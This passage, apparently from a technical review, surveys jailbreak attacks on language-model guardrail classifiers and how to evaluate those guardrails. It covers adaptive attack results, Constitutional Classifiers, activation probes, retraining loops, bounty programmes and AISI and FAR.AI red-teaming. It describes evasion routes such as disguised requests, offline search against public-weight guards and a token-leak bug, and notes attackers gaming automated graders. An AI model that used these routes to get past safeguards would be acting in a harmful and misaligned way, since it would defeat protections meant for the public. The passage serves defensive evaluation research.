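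Most of the increase came from repeated attempts rather than from learning from the replies. In a smaller test on 100 requests to Qwen, the attacker beat the layered defence on 48 when it could read the replies and on 41 when it learned only that each attempt had failed. The difference was not statistically significant. Hiding the reason for a refusal may therefore give little protection, at least against an attacker this simple.

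Repeating the experiment with a new random seed again gave 48 successful attacks against the layered defence, but the outcome changed for about a quarter of the individual requests. A single run can therefore give a good estimate of the overall success rate without reliably showing which requests the defence will block.

### What a convincing evaluation must report

A developer should first state what the attacker wants, what the attacker can see and how the attacker may change the text. Carlini and colleagues advise developers to assume that attackers know how the defence works. A defence may rely on a secret, such as a random key, but only if the defender can easily replace it and attackers can't extract it by querying the system. RPO's suffix is a poor secret by this standard, since the protected model's replies sometimes mention it.

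The developer should then finish the guard, including its threshold, before designing the final attack. Athalye and colleagues compare this attack to a test set in ordinary machine learning. If the developer changes the guard in response to the result, someone has to attack the new version from scratch.

The report should describe several different attacks and count the guard as having failed on a prompt if any of them succeeds. Suppose three attacks each get 20 of 100 prompts past a guard. If no two succeed on the same prompt, the guard has failed on 60, but counting only the best single attack would give 20. For a guard with public weights, at least one attack should optimise directly against the guard's score. Another should target the guard and the protected model together.

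Readers also need evidence that the attacks work. An attack should succeed on an undefended system and do better when it takes the defence into account. A graph of success against the number of queries would show whether more queries still help, but a flat curve doesn't prove that the remaining prompts are safe. The evolutionary search by Nasr and colleagues usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, yet people succeeded in every scenario where it had failed.

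All success rates should come with the following figures:

- the number of prompts, the number of tries per prompt and a confidence interval;
- results from more than one random seed;
- the detection rate without an attack;
- the false positive rate at the same threshold, on ordinary text and on harmless text that resembles harmful text;
- the total computation or number of queries the attacker used.

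A person should also read a sample of the apparent successes and failures. The attackers that Nasr and colleagues trained sometimes raised their scores without achieving the real goal, and automated judges also make mistakes. Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand.

Finally, people with full knowledge of how the guard works should try to break it. Nasr and colleagues suggest that developers attack their own system first, since they are often best placed to find its weaknesses, and then make it easy for others to attack. Most research groups can't run a competition with hundreds of participants, but they can run a basic adaptive test. Bayoumi and colleagues ran all eight of their full adaptive tests in about 165 hours on one consumer graphics card, which the attacker and the protected model shared.

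## Guardrail classifiers in deployed systems

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes full robustness to jailbreaks as probably impossible for any AI model. The company instead tries to make jailbreaks take a lot of work to find, and to fix the serious ones before criminals can use them. Developers can partly measure that work by recording how long skilled people take to break a system. Operators also have defences that tests of a guard on its own leave out, such as banning accounts, searching logs for suspicious patterns and replacing the guard with a new version.

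### Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained guards for Claude on data that language models wrote from a set of plain-language rules, called a constitution. The rules list both forbidden and permitted content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes high-school chemistry. The training data comes from four sources:

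1. A language model without safety training writes requests in every category, and both harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Automated steps translate and paraphrase these texts or put them into known jailbreak styles, sometimes several at once.
3. A language model reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks, including long ones and ones that take several turns.
4. Outside contractors supply harmless text, which helps to limit false positives.

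An input classifier trained on this data screens the prompt. An output classifier scores the answer at every token, so the service can stop it partway through. Let $z_t$ be the output classifier's logit after $t$ tokens, and let $\sigma$ convert a logit into a probability. During training, the predicted probability that the whole answer is harmful is

$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{j \le t} \sigma(z_j)$$

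The weight $\omega$ controls how much training uses the running maximum of the classifier's scores. At $\omega = 1$, scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 become 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. This matches the service, where one high score stops the answer and later low scores can't restart it. But the maximum trains the classifier on only one token at a time, which can make training unstable, so Sharma and colleagues raise $\omega$ gradually from 0, reaching 1 three quarters of the way through training.

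The method differs from minimax training in how it chooses attacks. If $A$ is a randomly chosen way of disguising a text, the objective is roughly

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[L(\theta, A(x), y)\big]$$

Training minimises the average loss over known attack styles instead of the inner maximum. Sharma and colleagues withhold some details for security, but the steps they describe include no search for the text that maximises the current classifier's loss. A low training loss therefore gives no bound on the worst case. People did some of this searching by testing a prototype, and the team changed the training data whenever the tests exposed a weakness.

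### The first red-teaming programme

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively participated. Participants, who knew the system's architecture, could earn up to $15,000 per report for finding one strategy that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer by counting how many key facts the answer shared with answers from a model without safeguards. An answer was a success if it scored at least half the average score of the answers from the model without safeguards.

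None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions at this standard, although nine answered more than six. When the team required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five. Sharma and colleagues say many high-scoring answers exploited the grading and were less useful than their scores suggest.

One report did seem to answer everything, but it relied on a software bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. The team did not count the report against the classifier, but the bug would have been just as useful to a real attacker as fooling the classifier.

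The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version on chemical-weapons rules alone. It blocked over 95% of automatically generated jailbreaks in styles left out of its training, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000. A second version, which used the improved method with the prototype's broader rules, had a false positive rate of about 1.74%. The red-teamers never attacked either improved version, so the programme's result applies only to the prototype and not to the versions with low refusal rates.

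### Judging the whole exchange

Later testing showed that attackers could beat separate input and output classifiers when neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful on its own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that such attacks can also make the model's answers worse. One attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. The large gap suggests that an attacker might find one that reduces accuracy less.

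Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier, which reads the prompt first and then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it, always with the prompt in view. It cost 50% more to run than the older pair. They then reduced the cost with a cascade, in which a small classifier checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one. If the first stage costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and the first passes on a share $r$, the average cost is

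$$c_1 + r\,c_2$$

Their first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. With $c_2 = 1$, the total is $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. Reducing the first stage's compute therefore saves far more than passing on fewer exchanges.

In a simple cascade, both stages have to flag an attack before the system blocks it, so an attacker needs to fool only one. The team therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. A false alarm at this stage only triggers a second check. OpenAI also uses a cascade, but according to Cunningham and colleagues, its first stage checks whether a conversation is about a sensitive topic such as biology, whereas Anthropic's checks for jailbreaks.

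### Probes on the model's activations

The final system's first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers that the protected model already computes while writing its answer. A probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate four-billion-parameter model. An attacker can't compute gradients through the probe without the protected model's weights, which Anthropic keeps private.

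Each training exchange has a single label, which causes a problem at the start of an answer. If a harmful and a harmless answer share the same opening, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a score of 0.5 on that opening, even though it contains nothing harmful. Cunningham and colleagues average the logits over 16 tokens to get $\bar{z}_t$ and then weight each position's loss by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t}}{\sum_k e^{\bar{z}_k}}$$

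With averaged logits of −4, −4 and 2, the third position gets 99.5% of the weight, so the probe can give the harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty. In a harmless answer, the same weighting heavily penalises a single confident false alarm.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe did almost as well as a guard fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, and their scores were less correlated than those of two separate guards. The team chose each combination's weights using the test data, which slightly favours the combinations. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests, so it could inconvenience scientists more than other users.

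In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku-based guard. The score for those exchanges is 55% of the probe's logit plus 45% of the guard's.

| System | Compute, relative to the oldest | Production traffic refused | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
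| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then probe and guard together | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The last system's reported 40-fold cost reduction is relative to the exchange classifier. Relative to the oldest system, the reduction is about 29-fold. The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers scored a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic alongside the live service. This rate includes correct refusals, so false positives made up at most 5 in every 10,000 requests.

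### What 1,736 hours of red-teaming can show

Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as an attack method that can "consistently bypass LLM safeguards on a majority of target queries" within one domain. They use a stricter test for their headline result. In an estimated 1,736 hours, no attack on the final system got answers to all eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The one high-risk vulnerability got such answers to six or seven of the eight, so it arguably meets their own definition.

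The final system has the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt and may well be the most robust of the four, but these counts don't establish it. Its rate is based on one vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts, so the 95% confidence interval extends to about 0.028 per thousand, which is above the 0.019 measured for the oldest system. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the team replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two systems.

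Hours are also an uneven measure of effort. The person who broke the final system took 30 hours, and the other 1,700 or so hours produced nothing comparable. Ten beginners repeating each other's ideas for three hours would add as much to the total. In the 2025 programme, the estimated 4,720 hours came to only about 26 per active participant. The four strategies that attackers later found for getting the oldest system in the table to answer all eight questions took 27 hours on average.

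A bounty programme can also miss attacks that other experts find. No attack in the programme got answers to all eight questions from either the two-stage cascade or the final system. But expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. The adaptive testing described in the previous section is therefore still necessary after a programme of this size.

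### Retraining a guard on its failures in production

Developers can retrain a guard on the attacks that got past it. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (August 2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter guard that the Chinese company Sangfor has updated this way since April 2026. The failures come from real attackers and customers, unlike in co-evolving training.

Sangfor looks for two kinds of failure. The first is a familiar harmful request in a new disguise. Its security staff collect these from customers, internal exercises, research papers and online forums. The second is a kind of harm missing from the training data, such as help with gambling. Customers report many of these, and software also searches live traffic for unfamiliar content. It gives each conversation $x$ a novelty score based on its ten nearest training examples $x_1, \dots, x_{10}$:

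$$s(x) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\big(1 - \cos(\phi(x), \phi(x_i))\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is an embedding, and the cosine is close to 1 for texts with similar meanings. The software keeps conversations that score above the 99th percentile for the training data and groups similar ones together. Once a group has at least 30 members, staff decide whether it is noise, a new harm or a harmless change in traffic.

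After staff confirm a failure, language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples based on it. The current guard classifies each example eight times. The system keeps every example that the guard misclassifies at least once or classifies with low confidence, along with some of the easy ones. It then retrains the guard from the base model on everything it has kept so far. The new version goes live if its F1 score is at least 95% on the new threat and falls by no more than five points on any earlier one.

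The table shows F1 scores before the first update and after the sixth.

| Threat | Before | After six updates |
|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 72.7% | 96.2% |
| False claims about territory | 21.6% | 99.1% |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0% | 99.2% |
| Help with gambling | 52.4% | 98.2% |
| Role-play framing | 84.1% | 97.9% |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | 58.0% | 97.0% |

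Some of the improvement came from flagging fewer harmless prompts. The original guard flagged 67% of harmless role-play prompts, and the version trained on role-play flagged 1.7%, while detection of harmful role-play prompts stayed near 97%. Scores on six general benchmarks changed by between −0.2 and +3.0 points over the six updates. Each update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the older manual process. By June, the system had dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. Staff took over the other, an attack in a language with little training data, after the system failed on it twice.

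The loop handles only single requests or one request with its answer, so it misses attacks spread over a conversation. Someone who sends fewer than 30 similar prompts won't trigger the automatic search, and neither will harmful text that resembles the training data in meaning. People may still report these cases, but only if they notice them. The tests used fixed prompts, so they show that the guard learned each new threat, but not how long an attacker would need to get around the updated version.

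### What operators can do about repeated attempts

An attacker who needs many attempts is exposed to account bans. Suppose a search needs $Q$ queries, the guard blocks a share $f$ of them, and the operator bans an account after $b$ blocks. Each account lasts for about $b/f$ queries, so the attacker needs about

$$\frac{Qf}{b}$$

accounts. With an invented policy of ten blocks and a search in which half the queries fail, an account lasts for 20 queries. If the attacker needed 198,000 queries, the number of attempts behind the one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's final system, this would take 9,900 accounts. A search that needed 46 queries, like the median successful attack on PIGuard, would take three. Bans are therefore effective only if the guard already forces attackers to make many attempts.

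Banning accounts after repeated blocks is practical only if the guard has a low false positive rate. Suppose the limit is ten blocks. If the guard wrongly blocked 0.05% of a harmless user's prompts, that user would reach the limit after about 20,000 prompts. At the 44% refusal rate of Anthropic's first prototype, they would reach it after about 23. A biologist might reach it much sooner than the average user, so an operator would probably want a person to review such accounts before banning them.

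Rate limits slow the search but don't stop it. At 1,000 queries a day, 198,000 queries would take one account more than six months, but an attacker with 100 accounts could finish in two days. Limits work better when the operator can link accounts that belong to the same person.

Attackers learn less from each query if the system hides the guard's score and whether the guard or the protected model refused. With Fable 5, Anthropic tells users when a classifier has blocked a request and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This is more useful to honest users, and the small effect of hiding refusal reasons in tests by Bayoumi and colleagues suggests that disclosing the block may weaken the defence only modestly.

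Developers can quickly retrain a guardrail classifier to block a successful attack, but only after someone discovers the attack. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests.

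Operators can also plan for small failures by blocking more than necessary. Anthropic sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that only slightly weakens the classifier then reaches content within this margin, while more dangerous content stays blocked. Anthropic places the Amazon finding within the margin because every weaker model it tested could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic also uses access controls and safety training, and it monitors past conversations, which can expose an attacker after a jailbreak has worked.

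Guards with public weights lack most of these protections. An attacker can run one privately and make unlimited attempts without leaving any record. If a hosted service uses that guard, the attacker can search offline and send the service only the most promising prompts. The operator can still ban accounts, but may see too few failed attempts to notice the attack. Retraining protects the service only if the operator keeps the new weights private, and attacks on the old version may still transfer to the new one. When the protected model's weights are public too, anyone running it can leave out the guard.

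### Government and independent tests

According to Computer Weekly, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. Every system it tested was still vulnerable. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, the head of the institute's red team, describes an increase from ten minutes to seven hours within six months for some models. Capability scores explained only about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance, and Davies attributes the progress to investment in safeguards.

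In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that an automated attack had found universal jailbreaks against both Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier for GPT-5. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's red team later took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. AISI shares its findings with the companies. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, its tests of biological safeguards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent exposed over a dozen vulnerabilities and led to changes in classifier training. The testers had access that ordinary attackers lack, including to versions of the model without safety training.

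ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying that neither over 1,000 hours of an external bounty programme nor tests by outside organisations produced a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the June fix and considered both extraordinarily strong. SecurityWeek reports that when a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken the model, Anthropic replied that getting past the model's own refusals doesn't switch off the separate classifiers. Anthropic also said that some of the published answers came from other models and that the rest contained only public information.

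The system card for Fable 5.1, the next version, says that Anthropic has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Critical is the highest of five levels on a draft scale that Anthropic published after Fable 5's return. A jailbreak's level depends on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to use and to find. The statement doesn't rule out less serious jailbreaks. The card also says that the safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, though they still trigger more often than those of another Claude model, Opus 5.

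In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) used the same attacks to compare companies. In June and July 2026, their organisation, FAR.AI, tested 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 that an expert had chosen. A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in one domain, such as biology or hacking.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
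|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. The test measures each company's whole system, so it can't separate the effect of the classifiers from that of the model's safety training. Because of the cost, Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which they describe as particularly effective against the most robust systems.

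Even for fixed attacks, a test with no successes does not rule out undiscovered jailbreaks. If 1,000 random trials produce no successes, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the combinations work. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so around 300,000 could still work.
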